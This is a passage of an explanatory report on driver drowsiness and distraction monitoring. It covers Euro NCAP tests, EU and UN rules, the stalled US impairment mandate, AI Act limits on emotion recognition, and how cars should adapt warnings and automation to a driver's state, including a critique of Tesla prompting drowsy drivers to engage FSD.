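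For drowsiness, the second option is open only to cars that can also detect microsleep and sleep. This could matter on the nurse's drive, because she would look wide awake for a few minutes after the lorry swings out, and the car might reasonably stop treating her as drowsy. When her drowsiness returned, a car that could recognise a long eyelid closure would have another chance to detect it.

Euro NCAP doesn't allow drivers to restore normal sensitivity themselves. It doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that a sleepy driver may want to cancel early warnings that irritate her without knowing how close she is to falling asleep. The car must also switch the monitoring on at the start of every journey. The driver can still turn the whole system off, as long as this takes more than one quick push of a button, so the ban on restoring normal sensitivity is less strict than it seems.

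### What the testers can check

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) tests for microsleep and sleep by having a driver close her eyes on a track. The laboratory times the warning, with a tolerance of 0.2 seconds. To simulate an unresponsive driver, she keeps her eyes closed for at least 13 seconds. Drowsiness is harder to test this way because a driver can't make herself reach 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale on request, so Euro NCAP relies mainly on a dossier from the manufacturer, although it reserves the right to investigate the system itself.

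The manufacturer must show that the system works for drivers aged 16 to 80, for all skin tones, for beards longer than 15 centimetres and for eye openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. The system must also work in darkness, through clear glasses with thick rims and when the driver wears a face mask. During the track tests, the driver wears a randomly chosen accessory that covers part of the face. These requirements address several of the groups for which the drowsiness classifiers in the ALFIE audit performed poorly. However, the track tests check only a few cases, and the evidence that the system detects drowsiness equally well for all these groups comes from the manufacturer.

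Euro NCAP also checks for false alarms, mainly by driving each car on public roads and noting unwarranted warnings. It can withhold or withdraw a feature's points if the feature causes serious acceptance problems.

### Assisted driving as a remedy and a risk

Euro NCAP accepts assisted driving (adaptive cruise control and lane centring together) as a response to microsleep and sleep, but not to drowsiness. If the nurse has stopped steering, it is better for the car to steer than for nobody to. But once she wakes, she has to supervise a Level 2 system while still very sleepy and with little to do.

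Euro NCAP's separate *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) covers drivers who fall asleep or become unresponsive while assisted driving is on. For microsleep or sleep, the car earns points if it both warns the driver and increases its distance from the vehicle in front. If the driver is unresponsive, the car must keep steering while it slows to a stop or a very low speed. It can earn up to five extra points if it can first move to the slowest lane or the emergency lane.

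The same protocol gives a bonus to cars that lock the driver out of assisted driving for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within half an hour. It also caps the score for assistance at the score for keeping the driver engaged, so excellent steering can't make up for weak monitoring. A car that offers assisted driving must score at least half marks both for its monitoring in that mode and for how well it cooperates with the driver's steering, or it loses all its driver monitoring points in the main safety rating.

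Under these rules, one of the two BlueCruise drivers would have been detected as distracted. Euro NCAP's standard definition of short distraction is a total of 10 seconds looking away from the road within any 30, and the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. The Philadelphia driver's case is less clear because Euro NCAP tests phones held against the windscreen, but not in the centre of the driver's view, where a system that tracks only gaze direction would be least able to distinguish a phone from the road.

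### The warnings EU law requires

EU law requires much less than Euro NCAP rewards. The 2019 General Safety Regulation requires two warnings, and the European Commission sets their technical details.

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Required in new types from | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Required in all new vehicles from | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Latest trigger | 8 on the Karolinska scale | Looking down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more |
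| Switches on above | 70 km/h | 20 km/h |
| What the driver can turn off | The warnings, but not the system | The warnings, the system or both, as the manufacturer chooses |

Both warnings come back on when the driver next starts the car. Manufacturers of small series and special-purpose vehicles have two more years to add the distraction warning, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026).

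The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires cars to look for signs of drowsiness in how the driver handles the car, such as fewer small steering corrections, more large and fast ones, or more weaving. Bodily measurements may supplement these signs but not replace them. Relying on these signs is a weakness when lane centring is on, because the car is then doing the steering. The regulation also lets manufacturers define situations in which the drowsiness system switches itself off, and it doesn't rule out lane centring as one of them.

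To get approval, a manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% on an open road. It can therefore miss more than half the drowsy episodes and still be legal. The Commission explains that it set an attainable level because the technology measures sleepiness indirectly and is still fairly immature. (A manufacturer can instead pass by meeting a formula intended to ensure a sensitivity above 20% for 95% of participants.)

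The scoring is lenient in other ways too. If a participant's successive ratings are 7, 8 and 7 and the system gives no warning, the manufacturer counts the silence as correct rather than as a miss. The pass mark also ignores false alarms. A device that sounded every five minutes regardless of the driver's state would have perfect sensitivity, and only the regulation's general requirement to minimise errors could keep it from passing.

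The distraction rules in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) apply when a driver looks at the lower part of the cabin, roughly 30 degrees or more below eye level. They cover looking at a phone on the driver's lap, but not at one held up against the windscreen. *Eyes On*, an article in the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, points out that the law requires neither a camera facing the driver nor facial recognition, contrary to some press accounts.

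These rules leave a gap for drivers who look away repeatedly, with only short glances back at the road. The car must not restart its timer for a momentary flicker of the eyes, but the manufacturer decides how long a glance at the road must last to restart it, and the minimum is 50 milliseconds. A system that restarted after a 0.2-second glance, as Ford's did, could comply. The official test is also easier than Euro NCAP's, because its drivers have no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair other than eyebrows, unless the manufacturer chooses to allow them.

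Similar rules will now apply more widely. In March 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations adopted one on drowsiness warnings, based on the EU's. GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records 35 votes in favour and none against. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) reports that a regulation on distraction warnings passed by the same margin. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gave 20 October 2026 as the expected start date.

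### Whether the driver is available

UN rules on assisted and automated driving depend more on whether the driver can respond than on how sleepy she is. The main rules for Level 2 systems are in UN Regulation 171, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Manufacturers don't have to offer these systems, but any they submit for approval under the regulation must be designed to keep the driver engaged.

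The original version of Regulation 171 bars a car from starting a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, while warning the driver that she is disengaged. If she doesn't respond to escalating warnings, the car must stop safely. During such a stop on a highway, cars that can propose lane changes to the driver must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane where it is safe. The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent rapid switching between standby and active modes, the problem that smoothing and separate thresholds are meant to solve.

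At Level 3, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping treats the driver as unavailable unless the car has detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the car's controls. If she seems unavailable, the car warns her, and within 15 seconds it must prompt her to take over. If she doesn't take over, the car stops. A very sleepy driver still blinks and moves her head, so she could count as available. The test can detect that someone is asleep or has left the seat, but passing it is much weaker evidence that she could understand a junction ten seconds from now.

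On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that it would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so they have until the end of January 2027.

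Governments are still debating how such a car should judge that someone is ready to drive. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend 6.2.2.3.8.1 (b)* (2026) describes an attempt to define where the person should have looked. It lists the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, but leaves open whether looking at one of them is enough. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed further changes, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs. If too little time remained for a handover, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state instead of switching off. It would also have to suspend activities such as watching a film as soon as the handover began. The safe-state requirement matters more for a driver who has just woken, because stopping a film doesn't remove sleep inertia.

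### The American rule that doesn't exist yet

Section 24220 of the US infrastructure law of November 2021 goes much further than the European rules. It orders the government to require new passenger vehicles to have technology that can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects impairment. The technology may monitor how the driver performs, measure whether their blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. It must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action from the occupants, so a breathalyser that the driver has to blow into wouldn't qualify.

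The first of these options refers to a driver who "may be impaired" without specifying a cause, so on a broad reading it could cover a driver impaired by drowsiness. However, NHTSA's work on the rule has focused on alcohol.

The deadline for the rule was 15 November 2024, but the law allows up to three more years if the regulator finds that a standard can't yet meet the general requirements for US vehicle safety rules. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. In February 2026 it told Congress that it still had no rule and gave no date for one. The agency says it remains committed to issuing one.

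Apart from the accuracy problem described earlier, NHTSA gives two reasons that would also apply to drowsiness. The first is that a US safety standard needs an objective test, so that a manufacturer knows for certain whether its car will pass. To test breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. A camera that infers impairment from eyes and driving would need entirely different test tools, which have not been developed yet. Euro NCAP avoids this problem by accepting a dossier, which is easier for a rating scheme than for a law that manufacturers can be prosecuted for breaking.

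The second reason is uncertainty about what the car should do once it is moving. Keeping a drunk person's car parked is probably effective, but stopping a moving car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences". NHTSA is still studying the alternatives. Meanwhile, it is considering giving buyers information about such technology through its rating programme. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, plans to add features that counter impaired driving to the criteria for its top award by 2030.

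### Emotion, fatigue and drivers at work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats a car that detects anger differently from one that detects sleepiness. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's preamble gives anger, sadness and excitement as examples of emotions, but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its examples of what is excluded include systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

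Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not affect most people driving their own cars, but a lorry or bus driver's cab is a workplace, so whether such a system is legal there depends on its purpose.

| What the system does | Private driver | Driver at work |
|---|---|---|
| Detects sleepiness and warns the driver | Not emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
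| Infers anger from the face and increases the following distance | Not covered by the workplace ban | Allowed only if the safety exception applies |
| Infers irritation from the face to assess attitude or performance | Not applicable | Banned |

The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use even where it is legal, and gives its makers extra duties. Those who use it must also tell people when they are exposed to it. ADAS&ME, which planned to use estimates of emotion in trucks and buses as well as cars, would now have to show that its purpose was safety.

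Stress is harder to classify. Like fatigue, it is partly a bodily state, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude general monitoring of stress levels at work from the safety exception. A system that reported only "high arousal", without naming an emotion, would be even harder to classify. Skin conductance doesn't reveal the cause of arousal, so the same signal could support either a permitted or a forbidden inference, and a sensor can't separate fatigue from emotion as clearly as the law does.

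### What the car may remember

The warning systems that the EU requires must not identify anybody. The drowsiness system has to work normally without biometric information such as facial recognition. The distraction system may use a camera but may not rely on data that establish who the driver is. These rules use "biometric" more narrowly than the AI Act, whose definition doesn't depend on identifying a person. A camera that reads an unknown driver's expression can therefore comply with the distraction rules and still count as emotion recognition under the AI Act.

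Both systems must work in a closed loop and keep only the data they need. Under the General Safety Regulation, third parties may not access these data at any time, and the system must delete them immediately after processing. An employer therefore can't ask for a log of how often the required warning sounded in a driver's lorry. If the company installs its own camera and sends clips to a manager, general data protection law applies to that separate system. The company would need a legal basis for it, and drivers' consent would be a weak one because they depend on the company for their wages and can't easily refuse.

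These limits make personalised monitoring harder, because the car would have to store the nurse's well-rested values and know when she is driving. The required systems aren't allowed to recognise her by her face, and keeping a record from one week to the next is hard to reconcile with immediate deletion. A manufacturer could let her choose a stored profile, as many cars already do for seat positions, but it would have to justify keeping her eyelid measurements in it.

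## Whether the estimate should have authority over the vehicle

If the nurse's car estimates that she is drowsy, it could warn her earlier, push back harder on the steering wheel or stop at the next service area. The estimate will sometimes be wrong, so someone has to decide how much the car may do based on it.

### The case for adapting

Every collision warning must give the driver time to react. *SAVE-IT Summary and Benefits Estimation* (Smith, Witt and Bakowski, 2008) reports that distracted drivers in simulator studies often took more than three seconds to brake for an unexpected hazard. A system that always allowed three seconds would sound so often that drivers would stop trusting it. Timing every warning for an attentive driver would rarely annoy anybody, but the warnings would come too late for a distracted one.

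Annoyance matters because a system can't help a driver who has switched it off. Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?* reports a British survey in which 82% of drivers felt safer with assistance systems, but almost a quarter found them distracting, irritating or intrusive, and some turned them off. Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's work on driver assistance, told the magazine that lane keeping assistance is "absolutely useless" when he is in control.

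Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné, in *Euro NCAP’s Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*, argue for making a car more sensitive only when its driver is impaired, because this gives the impaired driver more help and other drivers less reason to turn the system off.

### Warnings that follow the driver's attention

SAVE-IT, a five-year US research programme, tested this idea on distracted drivers. A camera detected whether the driver's head was turned more than 20 degrees to either side, and the collision warning system adjusted how much reaction time it allowed. A longer allowance made the warning come earlier. AIDE, a European programme, studied adaptation to a wider range of factors, including slippery roads and drivers' preferences, according to *Adapting Collision Warnings to Estimates of Driver Distraction*.

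| System | Where the driver's head is pointing | Reaction time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Anywhere | 2.5 s |
| Adaptive | Forward | 0.5 s |
| Adaptive | Just turned away | 1.5 s |
| Adaptive | Away for 2 s or more | 3.5 s |

The adaptive lane departure warning stayed silent unless the driver's head had been turned away for at least two seconds, including at least one second before the car crossed the line.

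| Trial | Participants | Result with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, distracted drivers | Ten in the group with ordinary timing | Warnings 1 s earlier led to braking 0.85 s earlier |
| Test track, drivers entering a destination | 26 drivers and 27 usable surprises | Braking 0.9 s earlier |
| Roads in Indiana | 14 for each type of warning | Collision warnings fell from 7.5 to 2.2 per 100 miles, lane warnings from 7.8 to 0.4 |
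| Roads in Michigan | 12 | Collision warnings fell by 60%, lane warnings by 88% |

At 110 km/h, braking 0.85 seconds earlier stops the car 26 metres sooner. Two of the ten simulator drivers who were warned at the ordinary time crashed, and none of those warned early did, but the groups were too small for this to mean much. In the track test, researchers analysed only the surprise events in which the driver had not looked up before the warning. The fixed group was warned later, so its drivers had more time to look up on their own. The cases that remained in that group may therefore have been the longest distractions, which could explain part of the 0.9 seconds.

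All 28 Indiana drivers worked for Delphi, the company leading the programme, and 22 of them preferred the adaptive version, mostly because it gave fewer warnings. In Michigan, where drivers could also ask for both versions, six of eleven did so and the others showed no clear preference. The fixed collision warning was more sensitive than most on sale, so that people would hear it during a short test. Adaptation would therefore probably remove fewer warnings in an ordinary car.

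Another simulator evaluation produced no clear results. Smith and colleagues blame its design, in which people used several unfamiliar systems in three ten-minute drives. SAVE-IT is reasonable evidence that a car can give distracted drivers more time while bothering attentive ones less. The programme left out drowsiness, although its final report acknowledges that a car sold to the public would have to allow for it.

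### Warnings for sleepy drivers

A distracted driver can recover by looking up, but a sleepy driver may already be looking at the road. Smith and colleagues doubt that a warning helps much when someone is watching the road but reacts slowly because of age or alcohol, since drivers almost always check a threat for themselves before braking. The same could be true of a drowsy driver, although a loud warning might also wake her up. The 0.85 seconds gained in the simulator is therefore a poor guide to how much time she would gain from a warning.

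A simulator trial of drowsiness alerts for the US Department of Transportation is more relevant. In it, 48 young adults drove with alerts and 24 without, and those with alerts had fewer drowsy lane departures.

That trial tested alerts and did not change the vehicle's braking or steering. Neither the trial nor SAVE-IT provides crash data for assistance that adapts to the driver's state, so the effect of such assistance on real crashes remains unproven.

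Collecting such data would take an enormous trial. Suppose state-conditioned assistance prevents a fifth of drowsy-driving crashes. For an 80% chance of detecting this, with equal amounts of driving in two groups, the number of drowsy-driving crashes needed in the group without it is about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8}{\ln 0.8}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{0.8}\right)\approx354.$$

The other group would have about 283. The largest naturalistic study recorded 905 crashes, of which roughly 90 involved drowsiness, so researchers would need about seven times as many drowsy crashes. If they used insurance records that didn't identify drowsy drivers, preventing a fifth of drowsy crashes would reduce the total by only 2%, because drowsiness is involved in about a tenth of crashes. Detecting that reduction would take nearly 39,000 crashes in each group. Insurers could reach such numbers, but only if their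 records showed which cars had the feature and whether it was on.

The evidence for changing the level of automation is weaker. MEDIATOR's first road studies, for example, tested how people reacted to the system's offers while a professional drove. In a simulator study by Halin and colleagues, 29 people could switch adaptive cruise control on and off. They used it less in complicated traffic, but doing mental arithmetic had no significant effect on how much they used it. If drivers adjust automation to the road but not to their own state, a car might adjust it to their state for them. The study is only weak evidence for this, because it was small and the car never adapted.

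### Predictability

Assistance is harder to learn when it changes with an estimate the driver can't see. The nurse might feel a strong push from the steering wheel at a bend on Monday and a weak one at the same bend on Tuesday, without knowing why. Halin and colleagues list mode confusion, in which a driver is wrong about what the automation is doing, as an existing problem with driving automation.

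When ordinary drivers tried the SAVE-IT prototypes on the road, they had little patience for elaborate features and hidden assumptions, and the team gradually replaced complicated methods of combining data with simple rules. A driver can learn a rule like "the car warns me sooner when I look away" in an afternoon, but not a steering weight calculated from eyelids, effort and time of day.

The best reply is to make the changes few, gradual and visible, and to keep the stronger setting for the rest of the journey, as Euro NCAP normally requires after drowsiness. This works well for warnings, because an unexpectedly early chime is harmless. But a driver swerving round a pedestrian needs the steering to respond as it usually does, so the limit on how much an estimate can change the steering should be stricter than the limit for warnings.

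### Autonomy

Drivers dislike interference, but advice doesn't always work. In one SAVE-IT simulator experiment, locking drivers out of a visually distracting task increased their minimum time to collision by 1.87 seconds, while advising them against the task had no measurable benefit. Live alerts about distraction made drivers look away less but did not help them react faster, and sometimes slowed them slightly. A report shown after the drive sped up their braking on later drives and was the measure they liked best. The nurse could learn from such a report how often she had nodded off, but only after she had driven home.

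Personal freedom is a weak argument against intervening, because a sleeping driver endangers other people. All three people killed in the two BlueCruise crashes were drivers of the cars that the Fords hit. Drivers who have done nothing dangerous have a stronger complaint, because they lose time or control when the system misclassifies them. If the system works badly for people with glasses or dark skin, the same people will lose out repeatedly. Even correct interventions would fall mostly on shift workers, who rarely choose their own hours.

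One way to respect the nurse's wishes is to ask her when she is rested. She might agree that the car should warn her early and route her to a service area when she is drowsy. She may want to cancel that agreement at six in the morning, just when it would be useful, so it should be hard to cancel on the spot. She should still be able to override any steering movement by turning the wheel.

### Responsibility after a crash

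With partial automation, the driver remains responsible. Palao told Autocar that a driver who crashes while using Tesla's most advanced assistance system is liable. However, the manufacturer can also be held liable. Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla's New "Full Self Driving" Technology* (2022) notes that Tesla may be able to argue in court that its drivers share the fault, but that some victims were not driving Teslas. In August 2025, a Florida jury put a third of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla and the rest on the driver.

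Adapting to the driver's state adds another decision for which the manufacturer could be blamed. Suppose the nurse's car classifies her as attentive, weakens its lane support and then lets her drift into a lorry. She was responsible for staying awake, but the manufacturer chose to give less help to drivers classified as attentive. If the car had instead detected her sleepiness but only sounded a chime, a lawyer could ask why it didn't do more.

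Investigators may also be unable to find out what the car had estimated, because the EU's required warning systems must delete their data immediately after processing. Keeping only the last half minute of data before a crash would help, but the rules for those systems would have to change. A simpler remedy is to guarantee a minimum level of lane support and braking whatever the estimate. The manufacturer would then be responsible for providing that minimum even when the estimate was wrong.

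### Drivers who carry on because the car will cope

Better protection could also lead people to drive when they would otherwise have rested, which would offset some of the safety benefit. This is called behavioural adaptation. Torque News describes a man who drove home in a Tesla after working for about 36 hours without sleep. He wrote that he had dozed off a few times and that Full Self-Driving "came in clutch", meaning it had saved him.

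Tesla's Full Self-Driving can change lanes and obey traffic signals, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners apparently asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. One owner who sleeps while the system drives said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that in November 2026, police in Ottawa fined a man they had found with his eyes closed and his hands off the wheel.

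These cases show that some people sleep while the car drives, but not how many. Videos of sleeping drivers attract attention online, and people have little reason to film drivers who stay awake. People also fell asleep at the wheel long before cars could steer themselves, so automation may not be the cause. A proper study would follow the same people before and after they got the system, and record how tired they were at the start of each trip.

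Behavioural adaptation is less likely when drivers don't notice the protection. Slightly earlier braking gives a drowsy driver little reason to skip a nap, since she may never find out about it, but a car that visibly steers for her gives her much more reason. If the car also suggests a break, she is less likely to mistake the extra protection for permission to keep driving.

### Offering automation to a drowsy driver

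Partial automation would keep the nurse in her lane better than she can, but she would have to supervise it with even less to keep her awake. Tesla appears to have suggested it to drivers in her condition. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that on 11 September 2025 a software researcher posted messages he had found in version 2025.32.3 of Tesla's software. One was "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," and another was "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused."

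According to Landymore's *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode*, Wired then reported that owners had begun to see such messages while driving manually. The wording found in the software and the owners' reports support each other, so the prompts were very probably real, though it is unclear how many drivers received one.

Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page from a version of its owner's manual, contains different advice. According to the page, the message is "Take a break", and the warning works only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving and when self-driving is not engaged. A driver who accepted the prompt to engage self-driving would therefore turn off this drowsiness warning. A cabin camera still checks her attention while FSD is on, but owners have defeated it with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves.

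*House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Tesla gave no immediate comment when Reuters asked about a congressman's complaint in September 2026, so its reasons for the prompts have to be inferred from its other statements. The prompts imply that help with the steering leaves the driver freer to concentrate, and Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* notes that Tesla has often posted about people feeling more rested when they drive with FSD. Tesla's leaders also cite statistics that they say prove FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. If that were true for sleepy drivers, the prompt would be good advice for anyone who was going to keep driving.

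Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026) reports that researchers told Reuters that Tesla's choice of comparison exaggerates the system's safety. Even a fair average would not show how safe the system is with a sleeping driver, because most people who supervise FSD are awake and can intervene to prevent crashes that a sleeping driver could not.

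Critics object that the prompt takes work away from the driver when she most needs something to do. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told Wired that removing more of a drowsy driver's physical engagement "seems extremely counterproductive", and Charlie Klauer of Virginia Tech warned that it could backfire. Electrek argues that a car that detects someone nodding off should pull over instead.

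In his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi accepts that offering assistance to an alert driver after a momentary drift is different from offering it to a drowsy one. In practice, the car may not be able to distinguish the two drivers, because cars infer drowsiness partly from drifting. Some drivers who are offered assistance after a momentary drift will therefore be drowsy.

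Whether the offer reduces crashes depends on what drivers would have done without it. Let $R_m$ be the crash risk of a drowsy trip with manual driving, and $R_a$ the risk with supervised automation. Suppose a share $r$ of drowsy drivers would have stopped if the car had not offered to help, and that everyone accepts the offer. As people come to rely on it, the number of drowsy trips is multiplied by $m$. The offer then reduces crashes only if

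$$mR_a<(1-r)R_m.$$

As a hypothetical example, if automation cuts the risk of a drowsy trip by 60% and a fifth of drivers would have stopped without it, the benefit disappears once people make twice as many drowsy trips. If 60% would have stopped, the benefit disappears even if nobody makes an extra trip. Tesla's argument is therefore strongest for someone on a long road with nowhere to stop, while the critics' argument is stronger when there is a service area two kilometres away.

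The prompt for drowsy drivers was a mistake, at least in the form reported, because it did not mention stopping or resting and encouraged the driver to think that FSD would keep her focused. A better design would keep the car in its lane while directing her to the nearest safe place to stop, and would not let her extend the trip. Euro NCAP similarly accepts assisted driving as a response to microsleep and sleep, but not to drowsiness.

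### Three policies for adapting

A car could use the estimate only to add protection, giving a drowsy driver more than the standard amount. It could instead adjust protection in both directions, giving attentive drivers less than the standard amount. Or it could skip the estimate and give every driver the protection that an impaired one needs.

To compare these policies using SAVE-IT's settings, suppose a car keeps the same allowances for reaction time but uses a drowsiness detector instead of head position. The detector catches 40% of drowsy episodes, about the minimum average that EU law accepts.

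| Policy | Attentive driver | Drowsy, detected | Drowsy, missed | Average for drowsy drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Add protection only | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.9 s |
| Adapt in both directions | 0.5 s | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.7 s |
| Impaired-level protection for all | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |

Adapting in both directions gives drowsy drivers less warning on average than no adaptation, because the car misses 60% of them and treats them as attentive. The car would have to detect more than two-thirds of drowsy episodes to do better than the fixed system. At 110 km/h, a driver it missed would get her warning about a stationary car 61 metres later than with the fixed system. Average warning time is only a rough guide to crash risk, but a late warning probably harms a sleepy driver more than an extra second helps her, which makes adapting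 in both directions look even worse.

The original SAVE-IT system had the same problem. A drowsy driver who faced forward would have received the latest possible collision warning and no lane departure warning.

Yet the system became less annoying almost entirely by reducing protection for attentive drivers. During the adaptive drives in Michigan, the car gave 23 collision warnings. The researchers calculated that the fixed system would have given 71 on the same drives, including all but five of the 23. A car that only added protection would therefore have given 76. The experimenters reviewed the 53 warnings that adaptation had removed and judged none of them useful. Giving every driver the longest allowance would have produced at least 76, and probably many more.

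The best policy depends on the function. Emergency braking acts so late that most drivers rarely notice it. If a manufacturer can make it act 200 milliseconds earlier without causing more false braking, every driver should have the earlier version. If acting earlier does cause more false braking, it makes sense to reserve the earlier version for drivers who are probably impaired.

Collision warnings suit the add-only policy if the standard timing is less sensitive than SAVE-IT's. Attentive drivers would then hear few warnings, and a driver whose drowsiness the car failed to detect would still get the standard warning.

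Lane support is the best candidate for adapting in both directions, since attentive drivers often cross lines on purpose. But the car should weaken its support only when it has positive evidence of attention, such as active steering and regular mirror checks, and no recent sign of drowsiness. A forward-facing head isn't enough evidence of attention. The car should also keep a last-moment correction for any driver, attentive or not, who is about to leave the road or enter the path of an oncoming vehicle.

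### Whether full automation removes the question

A Level 4 car can let the nurse sleep on the motorway because it can bring itself to a safe stop without her. But if it can't drive on the small roads near her home, it still has to determine whether she is fit to take over at the exit, when she may be groggy from her nap. The safest design would have the car take her to a place where she can wait, and return the controls only after she has been awake for a while.

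Suppose the car can take a driver all the way home, but she wants to drive and the car estimates that she is drowsy. Refusing to let her drive would inconvenience her much less than a forced stop, because she would still get home. That makes a refusal easier to justify, provided that the automation is safer than she is on that road.

Only a car that can drive everywhere and has no controls for its occupants removes the problem of a drowsy driver. It might still monitor them for a medical emergency, but a wrong estimate would then mean an unnecessary detour. As long as people can take the wheel, the car still has to assess their state, though less often as automation improves.

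### Sleepiness, stress and emotion

The case for letting an estimate influence what the vehicle does is strongest for sleepiness. Experiments show that sleepiness makes people drive worse, it usually lasts long enough for a car to check its estimate, and time of day and hours at the wheel provide independent evidence. An estimate of sleepiness can reasonably trigger a suggested break, earlier warnings and firmer lane support, but it should not by itself stop the car or overrule an active driver. If the driver also fails to respond, the case for slowing and stopping is much stronger, because the lack of response is direct evidence that she can't drive.

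The case for acting on an estimate of stress is weaker. Stress may pass before the car has measured it, its effect on lane keeping varies, and a fast pulse doesn't reveal its cause. A car could sensibly hold back phone calls and unimportant messages when traffic is demanding. SAVE-IT did this by estimating how demanding the road was from such things as nearby vehicles, speed and braking. Ten people rated how much attention the driving in video clips required, and the car's estimates correlated with their ratings at 0.79. This approach doesn't require an estimate of stress, and it also helps calm drivers in demanding traffic.

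An inferred emotion shouldn't change the braking, the steering or who is in control. Faces are weak evidence of what a driver feels, and people act on the same anger in different ways. The car can measure the following distance directly. If the nurse closes to half a second behind the lorry, the car should warn her about the gap whether she is furious, late or careless. It might use a guess about her mood to choose between a spoken and a displayed warning, since a wrong choice there would do little harm.
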